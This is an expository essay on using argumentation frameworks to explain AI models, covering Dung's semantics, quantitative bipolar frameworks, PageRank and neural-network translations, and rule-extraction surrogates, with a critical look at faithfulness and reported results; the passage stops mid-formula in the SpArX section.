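# Argumentation frameworks for explaining AI models: surrogates, built-in components and faithfulness

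## What argumentation frameworks are and how they are used to explain

An argumentation framework is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges show which arguments attack others and, in some versions, which support others. A rule determines which arguments are accepted, or how strong each one is. Computational argumentation, the study of these graphs, is part of symbolic AI, which works with explicit statements and rules. Much of it concerns reasoning from incomplete or conflicting information. For a little over a decade, researchers have also used it in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build the systems, use them or are affected by their decisions.

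Researchers use argument graphs to explain AI models in two ways. Some use the graph as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates an opaque one and that people read in its place. Others build the graph into the system, so that the graph itself computes the answer. Either way, one can ask whether the graph shows how the system reached its decision or only makes a plausible case for that decision.

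A bank might use a neural network to decide on loans. An applicant gives her income, debts and repayment record. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through several layers to produce a score, and the bank refuses the loan because the score is below a threshold. The arithmetic doesn't look like a reason for the refusal. An explanation might list which of her details counted against her and which in her favour. It might also show how they combined. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) uses the example of a credit application, with one variable that influences two others in an intermediate layer. Or an explanation might identify what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. These are all local explanations, since they concern the model's output on one input. An engineer at the bank may want a global explanation, which describes the model's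 behaviour on all inputs.

Explanations also differ in purpose. Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, in *Argumentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate explanations meant to win a user's trust or convince her from explanations meant to let scientists understand how a data-driven model reaches a decision. An explanation can serve the first purpose without serving the second, because a letter that satisfies the applicant may describe nothing in the network. Rago, in *A Little of That Human Touch*, adds a legal purpose, pointing to Article 22(3) of the European Union's data protection regulation, which provides for a right to contest an automated decision. In this literature, a system is contestable if a person can challenge its decision by changing identifiable reasons and having the system recompute the answer. The applicant therefore needs to know the reasons, and the reasons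 have to be connected to the answer.

### Arguments that attack one another

Most of this work builds on the framework introduced in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). The framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. The arguments have no inner structure, so only their place in the pattern of attacks matters.

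Suppose the bank's file on the applicant contains three arguments:

- a: the bank should refuse the loan, because the applicant missed three payments last year;
- b: the missed payments should not count, because the bank's own payment system failed;
- c: the payment system was working on those dates, and the account was empty.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. To decide which arguments stand, Dung first defines what it is for a set of arguments to defend one. A set S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. Let F(S) be the collection of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension, the most cautious of Dung's sets of acceptable arguments, is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. In a finite graph like this one it takes only a few steps to find:

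1. Start from the empty set. It can counterattack nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. The only such argument is c, and F(∅) = {c}.
2. Now see what {c} defends. It still defends c. It also defends a, whose single attacker is b, because c attacks b. So F({c}) = {a, c}.
3. Apply F once more. For b to enter, some accepted argument would have to attack c, and none does. So F({a, c}) = {a, c}, and the process stops.

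The grounded extension is {a, c}, and the refusal stands. Suppose the applicant then produces a server log, d, showing that the payment system was down after all. Argument d attacks c, and nothing attacks d. The same procedure now accepts d in the first step and b in the second, so the grounded extension becomes {b, d} and the case for refusal no longer holds, although a and b themselves have not changed.

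The steps also read as a short dispute. A proponent puts forward a, that the bank should refuse. An opponent answers with b, that the payment failures were the bank's fault. The proponent replies with c, that the account was empty, and the opponent has no counterargument. Dung developed his theory from exchanges like this one, and he wanted it to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his first example, two people whose countries are at war argue over which government is blocking negotiations.

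When an argument has several attackers, the dispute branches and can be recorded as a dispute tree. The argument in question is at the root, the opponent's attacks on it form the next level, the proponent's replies form the level after that, and so on. The proponent has to answer every attack on every branch. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) note in *Argumentative XAI* that such trees often come with proofs that an explanation exists, that it establishes whether the root argument stands, and that every argument in it contributes. These proofs concern only the graph, so they cannot show whether it reflects how the bank's neural network works.

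The grounded extension is a cautious choice, and it can be empty. In a well-known example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other. The grounded extension is built up from unattacked arguments, and there are none here, so it is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attack and defend all their members. The Nixon example has two, one for each conclusion. If a loan system faced a similar conflict, it would return no decision using the grounded extension but would have to choose using preferred extensions, even though the arguments and attacks were the same. So anyone who reads an argument graph as an explanation also needs to know the evaluation rule.

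Because the framework does not represent the content of arguments, almost anything can serve as one. Čyras and colleagues list pixels and other input data, rules, the filters inside an image classifier, the formal statement of a planning or scheduling problem, and outputs such as classifications and recommendations. This is why one formalism could be applied to so many kinds of AI system. Many "arguments" in this literature therefore lack the premises and conclusion of an everyday argument. A node may be a feature value or a neuron, in which case its meaning depends on the label someone gives it.

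### Adding support and numbers

Dung's framework fits the loan network poorly in two respects. First, an applicant's steady income supports the loan directly, whereas in Dung's framework an argument can help another only by attacking its attackers, which is called defence. Second, the network works in degrees, while an extension either contains an argument or leaves it out. User studies by Polberg and Hunter (2018), cited by Rago, offer some evidence on the first point, finding that support matched human reasoning and was distinct from defence.

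A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, repairs both. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, define it as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that gives every argument a base score. The base score is the strength an argument has before its attackers and supporters count, usually a number between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics is a rule that takes the base scores, attacks and supports and computes each argument's final strength. (Some papers write QBAG or QAF for much the same thing, and some let the edges carry weights as well.)

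The paper gives an example with four arguments, which can be read as a bank's file on a customer. Two are conclusions, "raise her overdraft limit" and "grant the loan", and two are facts, "her debts are high" and "her income is steady". The debts attack both conclusions (arrows marked minus), and the income supports only the loan (an arrow marked plus). Neither fact has attackers or supporters, so each keeps its base score as its strength. The overdraft conclusion has an attacker and no supporter, so its strength should end below its base score. The loan has one of each, so the outcome depends on which is stronger.

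Gradual semantics differ in how far the strength moves. To set out what any sensible semantics should satisfy, Baroni and colleagues sort 29 properties from earlier papers into eleven groups and show that two principles imply all eleven. Balance requires any difference between an argument's strength and its base score to reflect an imbalance between its attackers and its supporters. If the debts and the income are equally strong, the strength of "grant the loan" should equal its base score. Monotonicity requires strength to move in the right direction. If the base score of "her income is steady" rises and nothing else changes, the strength of "grant the loan" should not fall.

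These requirements justify treating an edge as a reason. If making an "attacker" stronger could also make its target stronger, the term would mislead readers.

Base scores can reflect the authority of an argument's source or the votes it has received, as Baroni and colleagues mention. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) derives them from users' preferences and tests the method in a robotics setting. When the purpose is to explain an existing model, the numbers may come from the model, and then the usual order of work can be reversed. Rago describes a method that treats quantities inside the model, such as the activation of a neuron, as strengths already computed, then checks whether the values of each pair of connected parts behave as an attack or a support should. The graph in that case computes nothing and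 only redescribes numbers that the model produced by other means.

### Three relations between the graph and the model

An intrinsic explanation is read off a system that uses an argumentation framework to compute its answer. A post-hoc explanation is constructed afterwards for a model that does not itself use argumentation. Čyras and colleagues divide post-hoc explanations into complete ones, in which the framework represents the model exactly, and approximate ones, in which the mapping from model to framework leaves something out.

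Their example of the intrinsic kind is a film recommender by Briguez and colleagues (2014), which reasons with rules that admit exceptions. The system did not recommend *Hulk* to a user called Ana because its argument against recommending the film attacked its argument for recommending it, and nothing defeated the argument against. The explanation consists of those two arguments and the attack. It matches how the decision was made, because the recommender had no other way to reach its answer.

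The survey's example of the complete kind is PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by the links pointing to them. The algorithm models a surfer who follows a random link from the current page with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page at random. With N pages, a page's score is (1 − d)/N plus d times the total score it receives from the pages that link to it. Each of those pages divides its own score equally among its outgoing links.

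In *PageRank as an Argumentation Semantics*, Albini, Baroni and colleagues first translate PageRank directly, treating pages as arguments and links as supports. The arguments' strengths equal the PageRank scores, but this translation violates some of the properties a gradual semantics should have. Suppose two pages are equally strong, but one has a single outgoing link and the other has ten. The second passes on only a tenth as much strength through each link, so the pages they link to can end up with different strengths even though their supporters are equally strong.

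The second translation represents each link as a separate argument with base score 0. A page supports its outgoing links, each link supports the page it leads to, and links from the same page attack one another because they compete for the same source. An argument's strength is its base score plus √d times the sum of its supporters' strengths, divided by one more than the number of its attackers. Albini and colleagues prove that each page's strength equals its PageRank score.

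A three-page web shows why the change is useful. Suppose page X links to Y and Z, and both link back to X. With d at 0.85, X scores about 0.49 and the other two about 0.26 each. If the link from X to Z is deleted, Y rises to about 0.46 and Z drops to 0.05. The owner of page Y might well want to know that the link to Z was reducing her page's score by almost half. The first graph shows only a support from X to Y and leaves the competition between Y and Z hidden in the formula, whereas the second shows that competition as an attack.

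Both graphs reproduce PageRank perfectly but would give the owner of page Y different explanations, so an exact match between strengths and scores is not enough to decide which graph to show her. Albini and colleagues preferred the second because its edges behave as attacks and supports should and because it lends itself to better explanations for users.

The survey's example of the approximate kind is by Timmer and colleagues (2017), who extract a framework containing only supports from a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with probabilities that relate each variable to those it depends on. They take the supports from each variable's Markov blanket, the set of neighbouring variables that makes it independent of the rest of the network once their values are known. The framework shows which variables bear on which others, but it leaves out some of the information the network uses to compute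 its probabilities.

In the survey's catalogue, most complete explanations are of things that were already symbolic or already graphs: decision problems, plans and schedules, logic programs, and PageRank. None of the four entries under classification, which covers the refused loan, is complete; two are intrinsic and two are approximate. The gap was not quite as wide as the table suggests, since Potyka showed in the same year that one gradual semantics corresponds directly to a common type of neural network, the multilayer perceptron. But an exact copy of a large network is as hard to read as the network itself, and a smaller copy is again only approximate.

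Čyras and colleagues say that the three-way division is not crisp and that some systems are hybrids. In one of their intrinsic examples, Cocarascu and colleagues (2019) use a QBAF to aggregate film reviews and produce a verdict on the film, but a language-processing step first extracts the arguments from the reviews. The explanation is therefore intrinsic to the aggregation but does not cover why the software took a given sentence for praise. Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, classify systems by whether the learned model and the argument model merge into one, whether each feeds its outputs to the other, or whether one approximates the other. They also say that the boundaries between their categories are not sharp.

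The older division is still used in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of surrogate models in engineering. The survey recommends putting an argument layer on top of a surrogate that predicts a simulation's results. According to the survey, this pairing should give faithful explanations. That seems optimistic, because the argument layer explains the surrogate, and its explanations will not match the simulation wherever the surrogate departs from it.

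### Why argument seemed suited to explanation

One reason to use arguments to explain models is that people may already reason and explain this way. Rago cites Mercier and Sperber (2011) for the view that all human reasoning is argumentative, and Antaki and Leudar (1992) for the view that most of what people say when they explain something is argumentative. If so, people already know how to follow an explanation laid out as reasons for and against, and how to answer it, which matters where they have a right to contest a decision. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) goes further and calls computational argumentation the most robust framework for transparency and accountability in legal AI, on the ground that legal decisions are themselves open to dispute and involve value judgments.

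Arguments can also show how reasons affect one another, which a list of factors cannot. Popular explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME give each input a score for how much it pushed the output up or down. Čyras and colleagues observe that SHAP already amounts to finding reasons for and against. However, *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) objects to such "flat" lists of scores because they reveal very little about how the model obtained its output. In an argument graph, later reasons can overturn earlier ones. In an example from Vassiliades and colleagues, a hotel's closeness to the city centre is a reason to book it, but then the price turns out to be too high. This new reason defeats the first, even though the hotel is still central.

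This is a good case for argument as a format, but a much weaker one for believing any particular graph. People find reasons natural, but a neural network may hold nothing that corresponds to a reason. Mercier and Sperber's theory even gives some cause for worry, because in their account reasoning serves largely to persuade others, and a persuasive format will persuade people of a wrong explanation as readily as a right one. The claim that argument suits people is also less well supported than one might expect. Rago and colleagues count the lack of user studies among the crucial gaps in work that combines argumentation with machine learning, and Rago adds that an argument graph alone is not yet a sufficient explanation for a human reader. Someone still has to turn it into text, a picture or a conversation.

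Presenting an explanation as an argumentation framework does not guarantee that it matches the model, so its faithfulness has to be measured. This literature mainly uses two measures. Input-output faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's on the same inputs. Structural faithfulness is how closely the surrogate's internal parts match the parts of the model they stand for. For example, a surrogate might refuse exactly the same applicants as a bank's model, but base its decisions on postcode when the model uses income and debt. It would have perfect input-output faithfulness but poor structural faithfulness, and an applicant who relied on it would contest the use of their postcode instead of the assessment of their income and debt.

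Some methods come without either measurement. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) combines a global account of cause and effect among variables with local explanations in the form of arguments. It validates the method on two benchmark datasets by showing agreement with SHAP and with pruned decision trees, and leaves measures of fidelity to future work. This agreement is some evidence for the method, but SHAP and pruned trees are themselves simplified accounts of a model, and such accounts can agree with one another and still miss what the model does.

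## Conflicting rules extracted from a trained network

One way to build a surrogate is to treat the network as a black box and learn only from the labels it generates. *NN2Rules* (2022), a paper on turning neural networks into lists of rules, calls this approach "pedagogical". Researchers also call such methods model-agnostic, because they work for any classifier. An auditor could apply one to a bank's model without seeing its weights or code, as long as the bank let her run applications through it.

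Rule extraction usually produces a decision tree or a set of IF-THEN rules. A decision tree runs an input through a series of tests until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that gives the answer. Each leaf corresponds to one rule, and exactly one of these rules applies to any input. Rules extracted separately can overlap, however, and two that apply to the same input may give different answers. Vilone and Longo, in *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI Method for the Automatic Formation of an Abstract Argumentation Framework* (2022), argue that existing extraction methods have no tool for handling such inconsistencies. They keep the conflicting rules, treat each one as an argument, and use an argumentation framework to resolve the conflicts.

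### From clusters to rules

Vilone and Longo start by running a dataset through the trained network and grouping the inputs by the class it predicts. For the bank, this would give one group of approved applicants and one of refused applicants. A wrongly refused applicant goes in the refused group, because the aim is to describe what the network does, including its mistakes. The OPTICS algorithm then splits each group into clusters, regions where many inputs lie close together. The refused group might contain one cluster of people with low incomes and another of people with good incomes but very large debts.

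Each cluster becomes a rule. For every relevant feature, the method takes the smallest value m and the largest value M found in the cluster, and these ranges become the rule's conditions:

IF m₁ ≤ X₁ ≤ M₁ AND … AND m_N ≤ X_N ≤ M_N THEN class C

Here C is the class that the network predicts for the members of the cluster. Vilone and Longo find the relevant features by removing, one at a time, any feature that the network can lose without becoming less accurate. With two relevant features, the rule is a rectangle around the cluster, and with more it is a box with one dimension per feature. The ranges are the argument's premises and the class is its conclusion.

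A box contains every member of its cluster, but it may also contain inputs from outside the cluster, including some that the network assigns to a different class. These shared inputs cause the conflicts between rules.

### How overlapping rules attack each other

The cover of a rule is the set of inputs that satisfy its conditions. Two rules conflict if their covers overlap and their conclusions differ. If one cover lies wholly inside the other, the inner rule undercuts the outer one as an exception. For example, a rule that approves people with low incomes and hardly any debt would undercut a rule that refuses people with low incomes. If the covers overlap only in part, or coincide, the rules rebut each other, which gives two attacks, one in each direction. Experts usually specify attacks by hand, but here a program can compute them from the ranges in the rules' conditions.

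Each attack has a weight, which measures how far the network's own predictions favour the attacker where the two rules overlap. If f(x) is the network's prediction for input x, and C_A is the conclusion of rule A, the weight of A's attack on B is

w(A, B) = (number of inputs x in both covers with f(x) = C_A) / (number of inputs in both covers)

Vilone and Longo give an example in which two rules share 50 inputs, and the network puts 20 of them in class Q and 30 in class S. The rule for Q attacks with weight 20/50 = 0.4, and the rule for S attacks with weight 30/50 = 0.6. They discard attacks weighted below 0.55, so only the attack from the rule for S survives. If the split were 20 to 21, the weights would be about 0.49 and 0.51 and neither attack would succeed, so the threshold prevents a single input from deciding which rule is stronger.

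Vilone and Longo call this threshold an inconsistency budget, a term Dunne, Hunter and colleagues introduced in *Weighted Argument Systems* (2011). In the original version, one may disregard any set of attacks whose total weight is within the budget, whereas Vilone and Longo test each attack separately.

To classify an input, the method selects the rules that apply to it and the surviving attacks among them. It ranks these rules with the categoriser, a semantics introduced by Besnard and Hunter (2001), in which an argument's strength is 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths). An unattacked rule therefore has strength 1, and a rule whose only attacker is unattacked has strength 1/2. The method predicts the conclusion of the top-ranked rule. If several rules tie for first, it predicts the class that the largest number of them conclude. If the classes also tie, the input remains undecided.

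In the example with 50 shared inputs, the rule for S ends with strength 1 and the rule for Q with strength 1/2. Unless other rules also apply, the surrogate predicts S for all 50 inputs and mispredicts the network's answer on 20 of them. When the inputs are split 20 to 21, both rules keep strength 1, and the surrogate gives no answer for any of the 41 inputs.

The categoriser ignores weights, so an attack that passed the threshold with a weight of 0.56 counts as much as one with a weight of 1. If both attacks in the first example had survived, each rule would have had a strength of about 0.62, and the surrogate could not have chosen between them. The threshold therefore largely determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. The tie-break is also odd, because a class gains votes in a region whenever OPTICS splits its inputs there into more clusters.

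### The comparison with decision trees

Vilone and Longo have compared their argument graphs with decision trees since this first paper, and do so again in *Evaluating Argumentation Graphs as Global Explainable Surrogate Models for Dense Neural Networks* (2025), where "dense" means fully connected. Their 2022 experiment used five public datasets of 12,330 to 119,385 records each. Adult contains US census data from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For Avila, the task is to identify which of twelve copyists produced a sample from a twelfth-century Latin Bible. The other three tasks are to predict whether credit card holders in Taiwan default, whether hotel guests check out, cancel or fail to turn up, and whether visitors to shopping websites buy anything.

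They trained a network with two fully connected hidden layers on each dataset and then extracted an argument graph from it. For comparison, they built a decision tree with C4.5, a standard learning algorithm. They scored both on eight metrics, without human judges. Four metrics describe the rules: how many there are, how many conditions they have on average, how much they overlap, and what fraction of the classes they can predict. The other four are the share of inputs the rules cover, the share they classify correctly, the share on which they agree with the network (input-output faithfulness), and robustness to small changes in the input.

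In each cell below, the first number is for the argument graph and the second for the tree.

| Dataset (number of classes) | Rules | Conditions per rule | Input-output faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2) | 294 / 4,064 | 11.8 / 13.6 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| Avila (12) | 139 / 1,614 | 9.0 / 11.4 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.12 |
| Credit card default (2) | 491 / 686 | 7.0 / 12.1 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
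| Hotel bookings (3) | 151 / 6,041 | 32.3 / 15.8 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| Online shoppers (2) | 108 / 52 | 2.0 / 6.3 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

The argument graph had fewer rules than the tree on four of the five datasets and lower faithfulness on the same four. Both differences were largest on the hotel data, where the graph had 151 rules and the tree had 6,041, but the graph agreed with the network on only 52% of bookings, compared with 97% for the tree. On the shopping data, both surrogates matched the network perfectly, and the tree had half as many rules, although its rules were longer.

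Even the score of 0.81 on Adult may overstate how well the graph matches the network. Some of the datasets are unbalanced, so a surrogate that always gave the most common answer might agree with the network fairly often. Vilone and Longo do not report how such a surrogate would have scored.

Vilone and Longo write that the tree scored higher on correctness throughout, but in their own results the argument graph scored higher on Avila and credit card default and the same on the shopping data. The tree's correctness of 0.12 on Avila is also strange, because the network was 91% accurate on validation data, and a tree that matched it on 59% of those data would have to be right at least half the time. Either the figure is a mistake or the measurements come from different data. Vilone and Longo also report much lower robustness for the graph, for example 0.04 against 0.99 on Adult. They treat a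 higher score as better, but their printed formula averages the change in prediction after a small perturbation, so a lower score would be better.

A surrogate's agreement with the network matters more than its correctness, because a surrogate should also reproduce the network's mistakes. *NN2Rules* describes agreement on those mistakes as especially interesting, since people often use explanations to understand a model's errors. A high overall agreement score can hide poor agreement on those mistakes.

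Vilone and Longo conclude that their rule sets are smaller and therefore more comprehensible, though the graph loses some faithfulness in exchange. Stopping a decision tree's growth early also makes it smaller, with some loss of faithfulness. They searched over the tree algorithm's settings for the most compact and accurate tree, but did not compare the two surrogates at equal size. A tree with 294 leaves might well match the Adult network on more than 81% of inputs, in which case argumentation would have had no advantage.

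The number of rules is also a poor guide to how much someone has to read. Only one leaf of a tree applies to each input, whereas many extracted rules can apply at once. On Adult, the graph's overlap score is 0.9. Vilone and Longo define this score as the share of all inputs that both rules in a pair cover, averaged over all pairs. If they computed it that way, the average person in the dataset must satisfy more than 250 of the 294 rules. The tree would then explain the prediction for that person with one rule of perhaps 14 conditions, while the argument graph would use the conflicts among more than 250 rules of about 12 conditions each. The overlap on the shopping data is only 0.15, but that still means at least 15 rules apply to the average visit.

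Boxes drawn round clusters can easily overlap this much. Suppose a network approves every applicant whose income exceeds her debts, with both scaled from 0 to 1 and applicants spread evenly. On a plot of income against debts, the approved applicants fill one triangle and the refused applicants the other. If OPTICS keeps each group as a single cluster, the box round either triangle is the whole square. The two rules then cover the same people, each attack has a weight of 0.5, the threshold removes both attacks, and the surrogate's output is undecided for every applicant.

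A decision tree also has trouble with this diagonal because each of its tests uses a single feature, but it can approximate the line with a staircase by adding leaves. That may be why the trees in the experiment were so large and so faithful. However, *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) argues that trees with single-feature tests are accurate enough to mimic neural networks only on very small problems with few dimensions. The five datasets here have 10 to 23 input features, and the networks have at most 32 hidden neurons, so the trees' advantage might not carry over to images or text.

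Vilone and Longo thought that a better threshold might improve the graphs. On Avila, strong attacks had left the graph unable to predict one of the twelve copyists. *An Examination of the Effect of the Inconsistency Budget in Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (Vilone and Longo, 2023) varied the threshold from 10% to 90% on five datasets, three of them from the earlier experiment. Most of the metrics hardly moved, though some changed on some datasets once the threshold passed 50%, where the number of discarded attacks rose sharply. Unlike in the earlier experiment, every class remained predictable at every setting. Vilone and Longo caution that five datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the threshold is not what keeps faithfulness low, and the shape of the rules seems a likelier cause.

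### Shortening a tree with arguments

If trees match the network better but grow too large, another option is to shorten a tree. Rizzo and Longo (2023), in *A Novel Structured Argumentation Framework for Improved Explainability of Classification Tasks*, do this with argumentative decision graphs. An earlier paper, *Towards Argumentative Decision Graphs*, had learned such graphs directly from data. Each argument in them has one premise, a feature with a particular value, and either concludes a predicted class or has no conclusion. Rizzo and Longo turn each branch of the tree into an argument and add attacks between arguments that lie on different paths. The grounded extension of the graph gives the same answers as the tree.

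Suppose a small tree first tests whether an applicant's debts are high. If they are, it refuses her. If not, it tests whether her income is steady, approving her if it is and refusing her if it isn't. In the graph, "debts are high, so refuse" attacks "income is steady, so approve". Both arguments apply to an applicant with high debts and a steady income, but the attack ensures that only the refusal stands.

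Rizzo and Longo's extension can remove attacks and merge arguments because it allows premises to be joined by AND and OR. In the loan example, the approval argument becomes "income is steady and debts are not high, so approve", which makes the attack unnecessary. The two arguments for refusal merge into "debts are high or income is not steady, so refuse", so the three leaves are now represented by two arguments.

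In Rizzo and Longo's tests on public datasets, the extended graphs kept the accuracy of the trees and needed fewer premises on average to reach a conclusion. They acknowledge that they did not test whether people found the graphs easier to understand, so the evidence is only about size. The loan example also suggests a drawback. No attacks remain in its final graph because longer conditions have replaced the conflict between debts and income, although showing how one reason defeats another was a main attraction of using arguments.

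These graphs explain trees learned from data, which can already be inspected directly. In *A Novel Model-Agnostic xAI Method* (2024), Kopanja plans to apply them to opaque models. Her doctoral project would fit a tree to a black-box model's predictions, using an algorithm that penalizes some errors more than others, and then convert the tree into an argumentative decision graph. Since the conversion preserves the tree's answers, the graph would match the black box exactly as well as the tree did. This would avoid the loss of faithfulness in Vilone and Longo's method, provided the tree was a good match. Kopanja cites their finding that an argument graph can represent a model's logic with fewer rules than a tree, but does not mention that the graph was also less faithful.

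### What the rules leave out

Vilone and Longo say that their framework represents the model's inferential process. That seems doubtful, because once they have chosen the features, every step of the construction uses only inputs and predictions. The predictions determine the groups, the positions of the inputs determine the clusters and ranges, and the weights are counts of predictions.

The method would produce the same graph for two networks that use the same features and give the same answers on the whole dataset, even if one had two hidden layers and the other had twenty. It would also produce that graph for a table listing every applicant next to the network's answer. Because the graph doesn't depend on the mechanism, it can't be evidence about the mechanism, even if it matches every prediction, as it did on the shopping data. Vilone and Longo similarly criticize earlier rule-extraction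 methods, which in their view only capture relationships between inputs and outputs. Adding attacks changes how the rules combine, but the rules still come from inputs and outputs alone.

The attacks may even make the problem worse, because they look like a description of reasoning. In Albini and colleagues' second translation of PageRank, an attack represented real competition between links in the algorithm. In Vilone and Longo's graph, an attack means that two boxes overlap and most of the inputs they share received the attacker's class. An undercut suggests that the network has a general policy and an exception to it, but it may have neither. The inner box may exist only because OPTICS found a dense group of approved applicants within a wide range of refused ones.

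The conditions of a rule can mislead in a similar way, because they describe where a cluster lies and not necessarily what determined the network's output. Suppose the refused applicants in one cluster all have low incomes and happen to be between 30 and 45 years old. The rule will include that age range even if age makes no difference to the network's output for people with low incomes. Removing irrelevant features beforehand doesn't prevent this, because age may matter for other applicants. A refused 44-year-old who read the rule might reasonably think she should reapply in two years, but the bank would refuse her again. To contest the decision, she needs to know which of the conditions is a reason for it, and she can't learn that from the rule. The bank could find out by changing her age and running the network again, but then the answer would come from the network, and the argument graph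 would have provided only a guess about what to test.

For some purposes, a description of behaviour is enough. A regulator will want to know if a network refuses nearly everyone from one postcode, whichever neurons are responsible. Vilone and Longo point out that a rule which contradicts experts' knowledge can be a sign that something went wrong in training. But both uses require the rules to match the network's outputs. When they match on only 52% of inputs, a strange rule may well be an error in the surrogate.

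To show how a network computes its answer, an extraction method has to start from the network's neurons and the connections between them. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) calls such methods decompositional and says they preserve the network's inner structure and achieve the highest fidelity.

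## A neural network translated into an argument graph and compressed

In *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, Potyka (2021) works directly with a network's neurons and connections. He shows that a multilayer perceptron (MLP) is already a QBAF if we treat its neurons as arguments. Each neuron in an MLP multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Potyka's translation keeps all of this arithmetic, so the graph for the bank's network would give every applicant the same score as the network, calculated by the same steps.

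So this graph can't match the network's outputs through a different computation, as a set of extracted rules can. *SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) makes the graph readable by shrinking the network before translating it, but the graph then no longer matches the original network exactly.

### Neurons as arguments

The translation works as follows:

- Each neuron becomes an argument.
- A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. The edge keeps its weight.
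- A neuron's bias determines the base score of its argument.
- The input values, such as the applicant's income, become the base scores of the input arguments.

Potyka focuses on networks with the logistic activation function, φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the usual range for strengths in a QBAF. A neuron with bias θ gets the base score β = φ(θ), so a bias of 0 becomes a base score of 0.5.

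The semantics then computes strengths in two steps. The first, aggregation, adds up the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, each multiplied by the weight of its edge:

α(a) = Σ w(b, a) · s(b), summed over every argument b with an edge to a

The second, influence, combines this total with the base score:

s(a) = φ( ln( β(a) / (1 − β(a)) ) + α(a) )

The logarithm turns the base score back into the bias, so the second formula applies the activation function to the bias plus the weighted sum, as the neuron does.

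Suppose the argument "grant the loan" has a base score of 0.5. "Her income is steady" supports it with strength 0.8 and weight 2, and "her debts are high" attacks it with strength 0.5 and weight −1. The aggregate is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. The base score contributes ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, so the argument's final strength is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)), or about 0.75. A logistic neuron with bias 0, inputs 0.8 and 0.5, and weights 2 and −1 outputs the same number. If the debts argument had strength 1, the strength of "grant the loan" would fall to about 0.65.

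An MLP passes numbers in one direction, so one pass from the inputs to the output is enough to compute every strength. Potyka notes that this pass is the same as the network's ordinary computation. His semantics also covers graphs with cycles, which MLPs don't have. In his example about a company's stock, the decisions to buy and to sell attack each other. To compute the strengths in a graph with cycles, one starts from the base scores and repeats the two steps until the strengths stop changing.

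Potyka proves that the arguments' strengths settle if W × P is below 4, where P is the largest number of attackers and supporters that any argument has and W is a bound on the size of the weights. The number 4 comes from the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. In one of his graphs, every argument has six incoming edges with weights of 0.7 or −0.7, which makes W × P equal to 4.2. After about 100 rounds, the strengths start to alternate between two states and never settle.

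Potyka also checked the semantics against 14 properties from the argumentation literature. It satisfies all of them, with the small exception that a base score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. Some semantics designed for argumentation do worse. In the popular DF-QuAD semantics, for example, an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1 make all the argument's other attackers and supporters irrelevant.

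These results assume that every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight −1, which is unlikely in a trained network. With other weights, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength may not cancel out, although Baroni and colleagues' principle of balance requires them to. In the loan example, the debts argument cancels out the income argument only if it is twice as strong. Monotonicity still holds whatever the weights. Because the logistic function always increases, a stronger supporter raises its target's strength and a stronger attacker lowers it, which is a good reason to call the edges supports and attacks.

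But "support" and "attack" describe only the effect of one neuron on the next. The applicant's income might support one hidden neuron that supports approval and another that attacks it, so neither word would describe income's effect on the decision. The hidden neurons also have no names of their own. In a real network, the argument labelled "Her debts are high" in this example would be something like neuron 17 of layer 2.

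Potyka doubts that the translation by itself helps people understand a network. He writes that the connection "does not seem immediately helpful" from a machine-learning perspective, because the graph is as large and dense as the network. Even a network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and two outputs, tiny by current standards, has a graph with 4,100 edges.

He expected the connection to be more useful in the other direction. One could build a small argument graph, treat it as a network, and learn its base scores and weights from data with the usual training algorithm, or join a graph of background knowledge to a trained network. *Deep Arguing* (2026), for example, still uses the semantics, applying it to QBAFs with weighted edges.

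### Merging neurons that behave alike

A single argument can represent a set of neurons instead of one, which, as Rago and colleagues note, makes the graph less dense and easier to take in. SpArX, short for Sparse Argumentative Explanations, decides which neurons to put together by looking at their outputs. The method has four steps:

1. Run a dataset, such as the training data, through the network and record the output of every hidden neuron on every input.
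2. Within each hidden layer, group neurons with similar outputs, using the standard clustering algorithm K-means. The distance between two neurons is the square root of the sum, over all inputs, of the squared difference between their outputs.
3. Replace each group with one "cluster-neuron".
4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF.

The user chooses how many groups to keep by setting a compression ratio. A ratio of 0.8 applied to a layer of 50 neurons leaves 10 cluster-neurons. The input and output neurons stay as they are.

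In the third step, the bias of a cluster-neuron is the average of its members' biases. The weight of the edge from cluster C to cluster D is

w(C, D) = Σ over i in C of ( (1 / |D|) · Σ over j in D of w(i, j) )
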